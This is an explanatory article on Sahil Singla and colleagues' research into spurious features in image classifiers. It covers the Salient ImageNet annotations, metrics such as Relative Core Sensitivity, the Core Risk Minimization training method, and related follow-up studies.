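# Sahil Singla's work on spurious features: Core Risk Minimization and Data-Centric Debugging

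## What counts as a core or a spurious feature, and who decides

An image classifier learns from labelled pictures to assign new pictures to a fixed list of classes. It can come to rely on anything in the training pictures that helps predict the label, even if it isn't part of the object. For instance, photographs of band aids tend to show fingers, so a network trained on them may recognise a band aid partly by the finger underneath, and can fail on a band aid on a table. The finger is a spurious feature of the class "band aid" because it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it.

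*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021), which uses this example, also measures how much accuracy falls when a spurious feature is corrupted. The study took the 65 band aid pictures that most strongly showed the class's top-ranked spurious feature, added light random noise to the region where the feature appeared, and tested a standard ResNet-50 (a common 50-layer image network) on them. Its accuracy fell by 41.54 percentage points, or 27 of the 65 pictures. Noise on another spurious feature of the same class lowered accuracy by 43.08 points. The noise was weak enough to preserve the content of the pictures, so the predictions should have stayed the same.

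The pictures come from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks usually learn from it by Empirical Risk Minimization (ERM), which adjusts the network to minimise its average error on the labelled examples. That average doesn't depend on where in a picture the evidence is, so if fingers predict the label well, nothing in ERM favours the band aid over the fingers.

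Sahil Singla studied the problem as a doctoral student of Soheil Feizi at the University of Maryland and finished in December 2022. His dissertation, *Reliable Deep Learning* (Singla, 2022), treats spurious features and adversarial fragility as related limits on how far anyone can rely on a neural network. Adversarial fragility means that someone can alter the network's output at will by making a change to the input too small for a person to notice. Singla's web page lists him as a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

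### The definition

For each class, core features are the visual features that are always part of the object, such as a cat's whiskers. Spurious features, such as the wires of a cougar's enclosure, are likely to occur with the object but are not part of it.

Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the class. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) shows this with a single neuron that seems to respond to mountains. It is spurious for Alpine ibex, ski and marmot, but core for valley and volcano. Simply deleting spurious neurons therefore won't clean up a network, because removing this one to prevent errors on ibex would also remove a core feature for volcano.

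The label also doesn't indicate how much a network depends on the feature. In the 2021 study, one neuron was labeled spurious for the drake, the hippopotamus and the American coot, all animals that people photograph in water. Adding noise to the image region that activated the neuron lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 41.5 points on drakes, 27.7 on hippopotamuses and 3.1 on coots.

There is a more formal version, which Singla and Feizi take from Fereshte Khani and Percy Liang. Write L for the label, C for the core features and S for the spurious ones. Then

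P(L | C, S) = P(L | C)

or in words: for anyone who already knows the core features, the spurious ones add no information about the label. Singla and Feizi call even this incomplete, since real data may contain confounding factors that the formula ignores. It also assumes that the core features are there to be seen, and a flame is useful evidence of a matchstick whose stick lies outside the frame.

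The wording of the instructions mattered a good deal. In early trials, the researchers told workers that a feature was spurious if removing it would not change the label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, which was reasonable because a dog with hidden legs is still plainly a dog. The researchers switched to asking whether the feature is part of the object, and limbs became core. This is a weaker test than whether the feature tells the object apart from others, so legs are core for a dog even though wolves have them too. The new question also dropped the "always" in the definition. A feature only had to be some part of the main object, so a lion's mane would count as core even though lionesses have none.

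### From neuron to label

All the labels start from one robust model, a network trained to resist small adversarial changes. During training, an attack alters each picture within a set limit to provoke a mistake, and the network learns to classify the altered picture correctly. Such networks score lower on ordinary pictures, but their neurons tend to respond to things that people can name, as Logan Engstrom and colleagues observed in 2019. Singla and Feizi therefore use the neurons of a robust ResNet-50 as detectors of visual features. They take them from the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. Its 2,048 neurons are far too many to show to people for every class.

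Hence a ranking. The score of a class is a weighted sum of the 2,048 activations. For each class, the researchers collect the training pictures that the robust model assigns to it, average every neuron's activation over those pictures, and multiply:

importance of neuron j for class i = mean activation of j × weight from j to i

The product is the neuron's average contribution to the class score. The method selects the five neurons with the highest products. Barlow, an earlier method that Singla developed with researchers at Microsoft, started from a model's errors instead, so it could miss a spurious feature that consistently led to correct answers.

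Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, did the judging. Each worker saw two panels. One showed the five pictures that activated the neuron most among those predicted as the class, the same five with a heatmap marking the responding region in red, and amplified versions that an optimisation procedure had altered to activate the neuron further. The other described the class with its names, a broader category, a definition, Wikipedia links and three sample photographs. The amplified pictures are meant for cases where a heatmap covers two things at once. For a cougar behind wires, for example, they brought out the wires. Workers seem to have made little use of them. The written reasons from the 2021 study contain the word "highlighted" more than 1,200 times and "amplified" 29 times.

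Workers then said whether the red region lay on part of the main object, on some other object, or on the background. They also had to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and give a reason. Five workers judged each pair of class and neuron. The pair was labeled spurious if at least three of them chose "other object" or "background", and core if at least three chose the main object.

The researchers also influenced the verdicts. Their instructions included worked examples, such as water behind an albatross, a flower behind a bee and wires that are not part of a cougar. Albatross, bee and cougar are all ImageNet classes, so for some pairs the instructions nearly gave the answer.

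Once a neuron has been labeled core or spurious, its responses can be turned into a mask without anyone drawing an outline. Before the network averages a neuron's responses into one number, it holds them as a coarse grid laid over the picture. The researchers rescale the grid's values to run from 0 to 1 and stretch the grid to the size of the picture. The result is a neural activation map, a soft mask that shows where the neuron responds. Maps of core neurons serve as masks of the object, and maps of spurious neurons as masks of the things that appear with it. To get a single core mask for a picture, the researchers take the largest value at each pixel among the maps of the class's core features.

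### Yield and cost

The 2021 study covered 232 classes, which the researchers picked for unusually high or low accuracy. In 2022, Singla and colleagues applied the same procedure to the remaining 768 classes and published the combined dataset as Salient ImageNet-1M.

| Round | Classes | Pairs judged | Core | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 232 | 1,160 | 1,000 | 160 |
| 2022 | 768 | 3,840 | 3,372 | 468 |
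| Published total | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,370 | 630 |

(The two rounds add up to 4,372 and 628, so two labels apparently changed on the way to the total.)

About one pair in eight is spurious. Of the 1,000 classes, 357 have at least one spurious feature. For 15 classes all five neurons were spurious, so those classes have no core mask. The 2021 round had already found three such classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt). The other 643 classes may also have spurious features beyond the five neurons examined. In the 2021 round, spurious features were more common among the fourth- and fifth-ranked neurons than among those ranked higher, and Singla and Feizi suggest that a thorough analysis may need more than five per class.

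The human labour was cheap. Each of the 3,840 new pairs needed five answers, and 19,200 answers at $0.10 each come to $1,920. The number of answers is consistent with the paper's report that 137 workers completed about 140 tasks each. At the stated average of $8 an hour, each answer took about 45 seconds, and all of them together took about 240 hours. By the same calculation, the 1,160 pairs in the first round add another $580. These amounts exclude bonuses, Amazon's fees and a later round of checking.

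This price is possible because each verdict is reused. Five people look at five pictures, and their verdict then applies to the 260 pictures of the class that activate the neuron most, and more loosely to all 1,300 or so. Paying ten cents for a single opinion on each of 260 pictures, for each of 5,000 pairs, would have cost $130,000 and produced no masks.

### How far the labels hold

Reuse is safe only if a neuron keeps responding to the same thing further down the ranking. To test this, Singla and colleagues took 15 of the top 260 pictures for every pair, including the five weakest, and arranged them in three panels by strength of response. Five workers per pair said whether any heatmap looked out of place within its panel and whether all three panels focused on the same visual attribute. Of the 5,000 pairs, 4,763 passed. The pass rate was 96.48% for core features and 86.83% for spurious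 ones, so spurious features were nearly four times as likely to fail as core ones.

In 2021, 152 of the 160 spurious features (95%) passed a simpler check that covered only the top 65 pictures. The designs differ, so the comparison is rough, but the later drop is what one would expect if backgrounds and other objects vary more than the main object does. The weaker spurious masks are one reason the 2022 paper tests models with core masks alone and treats everything outside them as context.

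It is unclear how strict the 2022 check was. According to the main text, a pair passed if a majority of the five workers (at least three) found the attribute the same, but Appendix F requires at least four. The published rates are decent evidence if three workers were enough, and rather strong evidence if four were required.

A larger gap is that nobody checked most of the masks. University of Maryland's *Salient Imagenet Dataset*, the project's website, offers 6,405,835 masks, five for each of 1,281,167 pictures. The 4,763 pairs that passed, at 260 pictures each, account for about 1.24 million of these, or less than a fifth. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining training masks may be of lower quality. The rescaling is a further concern because every map runs from 0 to 1, so even a picture that barely activates the neuron gets a mask with a full-strength peak. Users can restrict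 themselves to the top-ranked pictures, but Singla and colleagues did not do so in their own training experiments because they wanted the larger training set.

The check shows that the neuron highlights one consistent thing. It doesn't test whether the "core" or "spurious" label is correct, and that label still rests on the original five votes.

Voters can label a feature only if a neuron in this one robust network encodes it strongly enough to rank among the top five. Singla and Feizi point out that their approach may miss signals without a location in the picture, such as a person's gender or race, because a heatmap cannot display them. Those signals may matter most to anyone auditing a classifier that handles pictures of people.

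### Language models in place of the crowd

Feizi's group has since tried to do without the workers. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) object that the older labels depend on human supervision and cover only a few spurious features per class, with none for nearly two thirds of ImageNet. Their pipeline prompts OpenAI's language model GPT-4 for 32 objects or background elements that commonly appear in pictures of a given thing. Further prompts remove unsuitable candidates, including parts of the object, such as a laptop's screen. Five workers used to make this judgment. An object detector then finds the pictures in which each remaining candidate is most and least evident, and the researchers keep the candidate whose presence most affects the model under test.

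Human annotators agreed with the detector on whether a cue was present in 93% of cases on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and in 90% on ImageNet. This agreement is high, but the annotators were checking whether a picture contains a road, for example, and not whether a road is part of a fire hydrant. GPT-4's proposals were compared with those of other language models such as Gemini. The proposals overlapped substantially, but models that learned from similar text could well share the same mistakes. It would be easy to test GPT-4's proposals directly against human judgment, since the crowd's verdicts on 5,000 pairs are available.

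If the substitute is to look at pictures, as the workers did, further caution is needed because vision-language models also rely on context. Hosseini and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, recognised objects in COCO pictures 88.0% of the time with the strongest spurious cue present and 67.6% without it.

Other work automates different parts of the job but still relies on human judgement. *DEXTER* (2025) and *LINE* (2026) describe in words what the neurons of a robust ResNet-50 respond to, but use the crowd's labels to divide features into core and spurious. The two methods' descriptions match closely for classes that rely mainly on core features, though this agreement is between two programs. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores the neurons of a ResNet-50 against valid and spurious concepts, so the human judgement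 lies in choosing the concepts. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), software proposes spurious attributes, which annotators can edit.

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) had both human reviewers and a language model judge which concepts a classifier should stop using, and they report strong results with the language model as well. They measure success by the accuracy of the repaired classifier, which can improve even where the two judges disagree. They also point out that an expert may want to keep a "spurious" concept that is known to work well in practice, which the Maryland definition doesn't allow for.

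*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) makes the most fully automatic proposal, and it changes the definition. It counts a feature the model relies on as spurious if the feature rarely occurs with the class in an unbiased setting, and as causal if it often does. It measures both reliance and co-occurrence from the network, without human annotation. If the co-occurrence counts come from ImageNet's own photographs, fingers would qualify as a causal feature of band aids.

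## Measuring how much a model relies on spurious features

A researcher can use a mask that separates an object from its surroundings to add noise to either region and measure how far a classifier's accuracy falls. Singla and colleagues reason that noise in a region the classifier ignores should have no effect, so a drop in accuracy means the classifier was using that region.

The inference can be wrong, because noise adds grain to a picture as well as hiding information. If a network has rarely seen grainy pictures, the grain itself may cause errors, even in a part of the background that the network never used. A fall in accuracy therefore combines the effects of reliance on the region and sensitivity to noise, and networks differ greatly in how sensitive they are.

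### Core accuracy and spurious accuracy

Let x be a picture and c its core mask, which is close to 1 on the object and close to 0 elsewhere. Core accuracy is the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly after this change:

x* = x + σ · z · (1 − c)

Here z is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets its strength. The 2022 study uses σ = 0.25 throughout, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. For spurious accuracy, c replaces (1 − c), so the noise falls on the object. Both accuracies are averaged within each class and then across classes.

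"Spurious accuracy" is a model's accuracy with the object obscured, so a high value is meant to count against the model. But noise of this strength degrades the object without hiding it, and a network that is robust to noise may score highly because it can still recognize the object.

The 2021 study also used the names "core accuracy" and "spurious accuracy", but for a weaker comparison. It measured core accuracy only on pictures with spurious masks and spurious accuracy only on pictures with core masks, so the two numbers came from different pictures. The masks could also overlap. The 2022 version measures both accuracies on the same pictures, using one core mask and its complement, but it drops the 15 classes that have no core mask.

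The researchers also enlarge each core mask before adding noise, because the raw masks often miss part of the object. One round of this dilation replaces every pixel's value with the highest value in the 5-by-5 square around it, which extends the mask outward by 2 pixels. Fifteen rounds extend it by about 30 pixels, or 13% of the width of a 224-pixel picture. Anything within that distance of the object then counts as core. Fingers holding a band aid would mostly fall inside the enlarged mask, so a network's reliance on them would count as reliance on the band aid.

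### Relative Core Sensitivity

If noise barely affects a network, its core and spurious accuracy will be similar regardless of which features it relies on. Relative Core Sensitivity (RCS) is meant to correct for this by dividing the gap between the two accuracies by the largest gap possible at that overall level of noise tolerance.

Write C for core accuracy, S for spurious accuracy and a for their average, (C + S) / 2. With a fixed, C can rise only if S falls by the same amount, and the gap grows until one of them reaches its limit:

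- If a is at least one half, C reaches 1 first. Then S = 2a − 1, and the gap is 2(1 − a).
- If a is at most one half, S reaches 0 first. Then C = 2a, and the gap is 2a.

The smaller of these two values is always the one that applies, so the largest possible gap is 2 min(a, 1 − a), and

RCS = (C − S) / (2 min(a, 1 − a))

The result lies between −1 and 1. A positive value means noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise around it. The table shows the calculation for a standard ResNet-50 and for Swin-B, a vision transformer.

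| | ResNet-50 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92.22% | 92.93% |
| Core accuracy (C) | 84.47% | 91.58% |
| Spurious accuracy (S) | 57.59% | 88.19% |
| Actual gap | 26.88 points | 3.39 points |
| Largest possible gap | 57.94 points | 20.23 points |
| RCS | 0.46 | 0.17 |

### The study of 42 models

Singla and colleagues calculated these scores for 42 pretrained networks. About half were convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, which analyse an image by combining information from small neighbouring regions. The others were transformers, which divide the image into patches and combine information across all of them. The average RCS was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers, and they concluded that transformers rely more on spurious features.

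Two CLIP transformers scored lowest, at 0.12 and 0.14. CLIP is OpenAI's family of models trained to match pictures with captions. The two models worked "zero-shot", meaning they chose the class whose written description best fitted the picture, without training on ImageNet's labels.

Adversarial training lowered the average RCS of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. The entire drop comes from the networks trained against the stronger of two attacks, which average 0.31. Those trained against the weaker attack average 0.45, about the same as ordinary ResNets.

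The metric and some of these findings were not new. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) had introduced the same formula as "relative foreground sensitivity" in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 images in ten broad classes, with object outlines drawn by people. They had also found low scores for adversarially trained ResNets and, at low noise levels, for some transformers. Singla and colleagues acknowledge this earlier work. Their study covers far more classes and tests the networks unaltered, whereas the RIVAL10 study had to fit a new final layer to each network.

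### Do transformers really rely more on context?

In the table, noise outside the object lowers Swin-B's accuracy by 1.35 points and ResNet-50's by 7.75. This comparison favours Swin-B, the transformer, and is arguably the more relevant one for predicting whether a classifier will fail when the background changes. The ranking reverses when the measure also includes noise on the object. That noise lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by about 34.6 points and Swin-B's by only 4.7, so ResNet-50 has by far the larger gap between core and spurious accuracy.

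ResNet-50's gap is about eight times Swin-B's, but after normalisation its RCS is less than three times as high. When a is above one half, 2(1 − a) is the sum of the two error rates, so RCS depends only on their ratio. ResNet-50 makes 2.7 times as many errors with noise on the object as with noise around it, and Swin-B makes 1.4 times as many. But these counts include errors unrelated to the noise. Swin-B misclassifies 8.42% of pictures with noise around the object, compared with 7.07% of clean ones.

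A version of the score that uses only the accuracy lost to noise, dividing the difference between the two losses by their sum, gives 0.63 for ResNet-50 and 0.56 for Swin-B. Two smaller Swin models score higher than ResNet-50, at 0.78 and 0.81. Most convolutional networks still score higher than most transformers, so the claim isn't overturned, but it looks much weaker than the gap between 0.41 and 0.23 suggests. The two CLIP transformers remain near the bottom.

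Architecture may not be the cause either. Most of the transformers were trained on heavily altered images, and Singla and colleagues wonder whether such alterations damage core features. When they compared networks trained with the same self-supervised method, which learns from images without labels, the difference between architectures largely vanished. With one such method, DINO, a ResNet-50 and a small transformer both scored 0.34.

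The strength of the noise also affects the results. The RIVAL10 study used seven levels and found that the transformers' scores rose with the noise, while the ResNets' scores stayed mostly flat. A σ of 0.25 is close to the second-lowest level, where transformers look comparatively bad. Transformers also performed well when the researchers replaced the background with plain grey, which suggests that they don't depend heavily on it.

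### The test pictures and one odd score

The Salient ImageNet-1M test set contains 226,946 images and its training set contains 1,054,221. Together they make up ImageNet's entire original training set of 1,281,167 images, so most of the 42 networks had already trained on the images used to test them.

This probably helps explain the high clean accuracies. ResNet-50 scores 92.22% here, while *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports 81.2% on ImageNet's held-out pictures for a ResNet-50 from the same software library. The test set also favours pictures in which the labeled features are prominent, which may make them easier. A network can remember a training picture by any detail in it, and nobody knows how much this shifts RCS. It does make the comparison with zero-shot CLIP uneven. The networks trained to test Core Risk Minimization avoid the problem because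 they learned only from the new training split.

Another warning sign is that four networks score higher with noise around the object than without it. EfficientNet-B4 rises the most, from 87.18% to 91.16%. Noise could help by covering a distracting background. An error in the clean measurement, perhaps in how the pictures were resized, seems at least as likely, because EfficientNet-B4's clean accuracy is also below the 89.52% of EfficientNet-B0, a smaller model in the same family.

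Singla and colleagues use this network to argue that clean accuracy alone is not enough to judge a model. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 differ by 0.37 points in clean accuracy but by 9.23 points in core accuracy. This example fails if the clean figure is wrong, but their results contain a better one. ResNet-50 and the smallest Swin model have nearly the same clean accuracy (92.22% and 92.19%), but their core accuracies are 84.47% and 91.45%.

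### Removing the object

In *Hard ImageNet* (2022), Moayeri, Singla and Feizi turned the 15 classes without core masks into a separate dataset. They paid workers to outline the objects by hand, including skis, snorkels, hockey pucks and space bars. The workers first had to pass a drawing test, and five workers outlined each of the 750 test pictures. These pictures come from ImageNet's validation set, so the networks had not trained on them.

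The outlines also let the researchers remove the object and check whether the network still predicts its class, a blunter test than adding noise. They painted the object grey, painted a grey box over it to hide its shape as well, or filled the box with a neighbouring piece of the picture. With each method, DeiT-Small, a transformer with its original 1,000 classes, still predicted the missing object's class more than half the time.

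They also fitted new final layers that chose only among the 15 classes. With a grey box over the object, DeiT-Small's accuracy fell from 96.79% to 80.48%, and ResNet-50's from 94.25% to 69.39%. Guessing would give about 7%. This gives the claim about transformers some support that doesn't depend on noise, although it covers only two networks and 15 unusual classes. RCS at σ = 0.25 is nearly the same for the two networks here, −0.19 for DeiT-Small and −0.18 for ResNet-50, so noise on the background harms both more than noise on the object.

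The forced choice of label makes these results look somewhat worse than they are. A person who had to pick one of 15 labels for a skier with the skis painted out would also pick "ski". The objects in these classes are also smaller and further from the centre than those in RIVAL10, and ImageNet's standard cropping sometimes removes them, leaving only the context as evidence. *Corner Cases* (2025) also links the size and position of objects to the strength of spurious cues in the background.

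### Real pictures of the cue alone

Neuhaus and colleagues object to altering pictures. Greying out an object leaves its outline, while covering it with a box can hide much of the scene, and neither result resembles what a deployed classifier would see. They instead collected real photographs that contain a spurious feature but not the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. They also ask a narrower question, since they call a spurious feature harmful only if that feature alone can make a classifier predict the class.

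To find candidate spurious features, they looked for combinations of a robust network's neurons that vary together within a class, whereas Singla and Feizi had examined neurons one at a time. People then judged whether each combination corresponded to something other than the object. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. Salient ImageNet lists no spurious feature for 46 of those classes, including hummingbird (where the spurious feature is feeders), freight car (graffiti) and koala (eucalyptus leaves).

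For the class "hummingbird", the score is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of "hummingbird" to a random picture of a hummingbird than to a random picture of the cue alone. The overall score is the average over the 100 classes. A perfect model scores 1, and one that ranks the pictures at random scores 0.5.

The robust ResNet-50 used for Salient ImageNet scored 0.651, against 0.851 for an ordinary ResNet-50, which is consistent with the finding that adversarial training can increase reliance on context. Transformers show little sign of a weakness, since ViT-B, a standard transformer trained on the same 1,000 classes, scored 0.850. However, a photograph entered the dataset only if at least two of four convolutional networks misclassified it, so the selection probably favours transformers.

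Broader training data made more difference than architecture. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset that includes some of the cues as classes, raised ViT-B's score to 0.917 and that of ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, from 0.803 to 0.910.

Neuhaus and colleagues also propose a correction, SpuFix, that needs no retraining. A class score is a sum of contributions from the neuron combinations, and SpuFix removes the positive contributions of the ones people marked as spurious:

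corrected score = original score − sum of positive spurious contributions

SpuFix does this separately for each class, so a mountain can stop counting towards "ibex" and still count towards "volcano". For another network, SpuFix looks for the directions in that network's features that vary most closely with the marked combinations. It raised the score of the researchers' own robust ResNet-50 from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points. Stronger models improved less. ViT-B's score, for example, rose from 0.850 to 0.859.

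### Newer models

The 42 networks date from 2022 or earlier, but later models still rely on context. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of ImageNet validation pictures and pasted them onto 1,137 backgrounds that were progressively less related to the objects. All 35 models tested, including convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP, lost accuracy as the mismatch grew, with drops of 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and most distant backgrounds. Given only the background, six representative models predicted the missing object 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance.

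Hosseini and colleagues asked chat models that accept pictures whether a given object was present. On Hard ImageNet, Qwen3.5, an open model from February 2026, recognised the object in 98.0% of pictures with the strongest cue and 88.2% without it. In pictures without the object, drawn from the Spurious ImageNet classes, it wrongly reported the object 18.8% of the time with the cue and 1.9% without it. These gaps are for the most damaging cue found in each class, so they don't represent typical cases.

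*Escaping the SpuriVerse* reports worse failures. All 15 models tested scored below chance (40.7%) on 124 multiple-choice questions with misleading context, including OpenAI's o3 at 29.0%. But GPT-4o had already got these questions wrong when they were selected, which guarantees it a low score and makes one likely for similar models. On newly generated pictures with the same misleading cues, o3 scored 50.0%, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions. This is a fairer measure, though the researchers had again been selective, keeping only cues that sharply lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models. Newer models have since superseded the commercial ones in both studies.

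It is unclear whether warning a model about spurious features helps. Telling GPT-4o to watch for them raised its score on the 124 questions from 16.1% to 41.9%, but Hosseini and colleagues found no significant benefit for three open models, even when the prompt named the strongest cue. Context also does not always help models recognize objects. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), removing the background raised the object accuracy of the open model LLaVA from 62% to 71%, while the model InternVL did better with the background left in.

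## Core Risk Minimization: training a model to rely on the object

Core Risk Minimization (CoRM), which Singla and colleagues proposed in the paper that introduced Salient ImageNet-1M, trains a network to rely less on context. It adds noise outside the core mask in training images, the same noise that can be used to measure a network's reliance on context. The object stays intact while its surroundings become grainy. Context then predicts the label less reliably, so training more strongly favors learning the object.

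### The objective

CoRM looks for the network weights θ that achieve

min over θ of E_(x, c, y) [ E_z ℓ( f_θ(x*), y ) ], where x* = x + σ · z · (1 − c)

Here y is the label of picture x, and x* is the noisy picture from the definition of core accuracy, with core mask c, noise z and noise strength σ. The masks are soft, so a pixel with a mask value of 0.5 gets half the noise. f_θ(x*) is the network's class scores for the noisy picture, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. E_z averages the loss over noise patterns, and the outer E averages it over the training pictures.

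If every pixel counts as core, c = 1 everywhere, so the noise disappears and x* = x. The objective is then the average loss on unaltered images, which is ERM. Images without a known core mask can therefore still be used in training.

The noise covers everything outside the core mask, including harmless background, because the dataset has far more core masks than spurious ones. Singla and colleagues chose Gaussian noise because it is simple and σ controls how much context remains. The same formula also allows other kinds of noise and adversarial changes.

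Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tackles the same problem without masks. It needs training data from several environments, such as X-rays from different hospitals, and looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. A metal marker that one hospital places on its scans would fail this test if it predicted pneumonia only there. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2021 that IRM can fail badly unless the test data are similar enough to the training data. When they are, Singla and colleagues would expect ERM to do just as well. CoRM doesn't need several environments, but someone has to supply the masks.

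### Why some context should stay

Context is sometimes the best evidence in an image, but it can also mislead. In one example from Singla and colleagues, a matchstick lies mostly outside the frame, but the robust ResNet-50 still classifies it correctly because of the flame. In another, the same network mistakes a fireboat for an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky.

To see which case is more common, they compared two groups of pictures for each class: those the network correctly assigned to it, and those from other classes that it wrongly assigned to it. They averaged the activations of the class's core neurons and of its spurious neurons over each group. In 101 classes, the core and spurious averages differed between the groups in opposite directions. Spurious features hurt in 84 of these, where the wrongly assigned pictures had higher spurious activations and lower core ones. They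 helped in the other 17, where the pattern was reversed. (The paper's text puts the harmful share at 85%, but 84 out of 101 is 83%.)

The split probably makes spurious features look worse than they are. A picture from another class usually lacks the object, so its core activations tend to be low, and the network wouldn't have predicted the class unless something else had raised the score. For the remaining 223 of the 324 classes analyzed, the result is unclear because both averages moved in the same direction.

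Singla and colleagues want CoRM to fall back to ERM when a picture lacks the core features, as with the matchstick. Their training masks don't achieve this, because they use all the class's core neurons, however weakly those respond, and the rescaled maps always have a peak. The matchstick picture therefore still gets a core mask somewhere, and the noise may well cover the flame.

### Two practical approximations

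Averaging the loss over every possible noise pattern is impossible, so Singla and colleagues drew one pattern per picture. They found that networks overfit to this noise and became less accurate on clean pictures. To fix this, they left the noise out of randomly chosen batches, the small groups of pictures a network processes at each training step. For example, each batch could have a probability of one half of being left clean.

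The other approximation, saliency regularization, uses no noise. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = ‖ (1 − c) · ∇ₓ ℓ( f_θ(x), y ) ‖²

The gradient ∇ₓ ℓ measures how fast the loss changes with each pixel. Multiplying it by (1 − c) keeps only the values outside the core mask, and the penalty is the sum of their squares. A network with a penalty of zero would not react to very small changes in the context. The two methods combine easily because one alters the image before the network processes it and the other works on the gradients afterwards.

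Only the test masks are enlarged, so noise in training comes about 30 pixels closer to the object than noise in testing. The training noise also covers parts of the object that the raw masks miss.

### Results

The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks for 15 epochs (passes through the training pictures). They did not use random cropping, which normally shows the network a different part of each picture on each pass, because their masks fitted only the standard central crop. Each result is the average of four runs, with the spread after the ± sign.

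| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.37% ± 0.67 | 52.02% ± 1.95 | 12.12% ± 1.75 | 0.624 ± 0.035 |
| Noise | 73.74% ± 0.69 | 59.23% ± 6.36 | 11.49% ± 5.67 | 0.692 ± 0.102 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.06% ± 0.11 | 54.37% ± 1.66 | 12.37% ± 2.39 | 0.633 ± 0.053 |
| Both | 74.95% ± 0.19 | 63.86% ± 2.92 | 8.97% ± 2.95 | 0.759 ± 0.063 |

With both methods together, core accuracy rose by 11.84 points and clean accuracy did not fall. If the spreads are standard deviations, this gain is nearly seven times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for noise alone is much weaker, because the four runs varied so much that its gain of 7.21 points is only about twice the standard error. The penalty's gain of 2.35 points is even less certain.

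The baseline is also weak. Noise around the object lowers the ERM network's accuracy by 22.35 points and the best CoRM network's by 11.09, but it lowered the accuracy of the ordinary pretrained ResNet-50 in the study of 42 models by only 7.75. That network had already seen the test pictures and had probably trained for longer, with random cropping, so the comparison is unfair to CoRM. Still, ordinary improvements in training might close much of the gap between ERM and CoRM without any masks. Singla and colleagues call their results preliminary and say they wanted to show that the approach was feasible, not to reach the highest accuracy.

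### What the gain in core accuracy means

Core accuracy measures a network's performance on the same kind of noisy image that CoRM uses for training, with masks from the same robust network. A network that had only learned to tolerate noise would therefore also score higher. The experiment has no control network trained with noise over the whole image or over random regions, which would have shown how much the masks contribute.

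Simple noise tolerance should have raised spurious accuracy, so the fall is evidence against it. But the networks may have learned to rely on whichever part of the picture is clean. In the noisy training pictures, that part is roughly where the object is, so relying on it would raise core accuracy. When the noise is on the object, the network would rely on the background instead, and spurious accuracy would fall. RCS would then improve even if the network treated noise-free pictures exactly as before. The overfitting to noise that the researchers noticed fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

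The best reply is that the gradient penalty involves no noise and still helped a little. But the penalty makes a network less sensitive to small pixel changes outside the mask, which is close to what the test measures. Pictures with naturally different backgrounds would be a fairer test, and the paper reports no such test for CoRM.

CoRM also could not help the 15 classes without core masks, which may need it most. In Hard ImageNet, Moayeri and colleagues included outlines for 19,097 training images of these classes, partly so that others could use the outlines to train networks. They also caution that broad comparisons of methods for reducing reliance on spurious features often find marginal or inconsistent gains over ERM.

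### Random noise against stronger perturbations

Some evidence from tests without noise comes from Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. They tried a version of CoRM's noise method that keeps the ordinary loss and adds the loss on noisy pictures. Their masks mark the irrelevant region of each picture, and they used three datasets:

- Decoy-MNIST places a colour cue beside each handwritten digit. The cue gives away the label in training but matches a different digit in the test.
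- The plant dataset shows healthy and infected leaves. In the test, an average colour replaces the background.
- ISIC shows skin lesions, and half of the non-cancerous pictures contain a colourful patch.

Heo and colleagues compared random noise with the gradient penalty and with worst-case perturbations. To find a worst-case perturbation, an attack searches the irrelevant region for the change, within a set limit, that raises the loss most. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group in each dataset, such as non-cancerous lesions without a patch.

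| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plant | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Worst-case perturbation | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Worst-case perturbation and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The gain of almost 10 points on the plant pictures shows that random noise can reduce reliance on a background even when the test has no noise. The noise made no difference on ISIC, and it was the weakest of these remedies on all three datasets. Heo and colleagues did not test random noise together with the gradient penalty, the combination that worked best for CoRM.

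They explain the weakness of random noise with a small regression problem. Suppose that D irrelevant inputs all equal the correct answer, while the one relevant input equals the answer plus an error with variance 1/K. If training adds noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant input, the best linear model gives them a combined weight of

D / (D + K)

and the relevant input gets the remaining K / (D + K). With K = 10 and D = 10, the irrelevant inputs get half the weight. With D = 1,000 they get 99%. Independent noise averages out over many inputs, and a background can cover tens of thousands of pixels. A network can therefore recover a colour or texture from the whole region even when noise obscures every single pixel.

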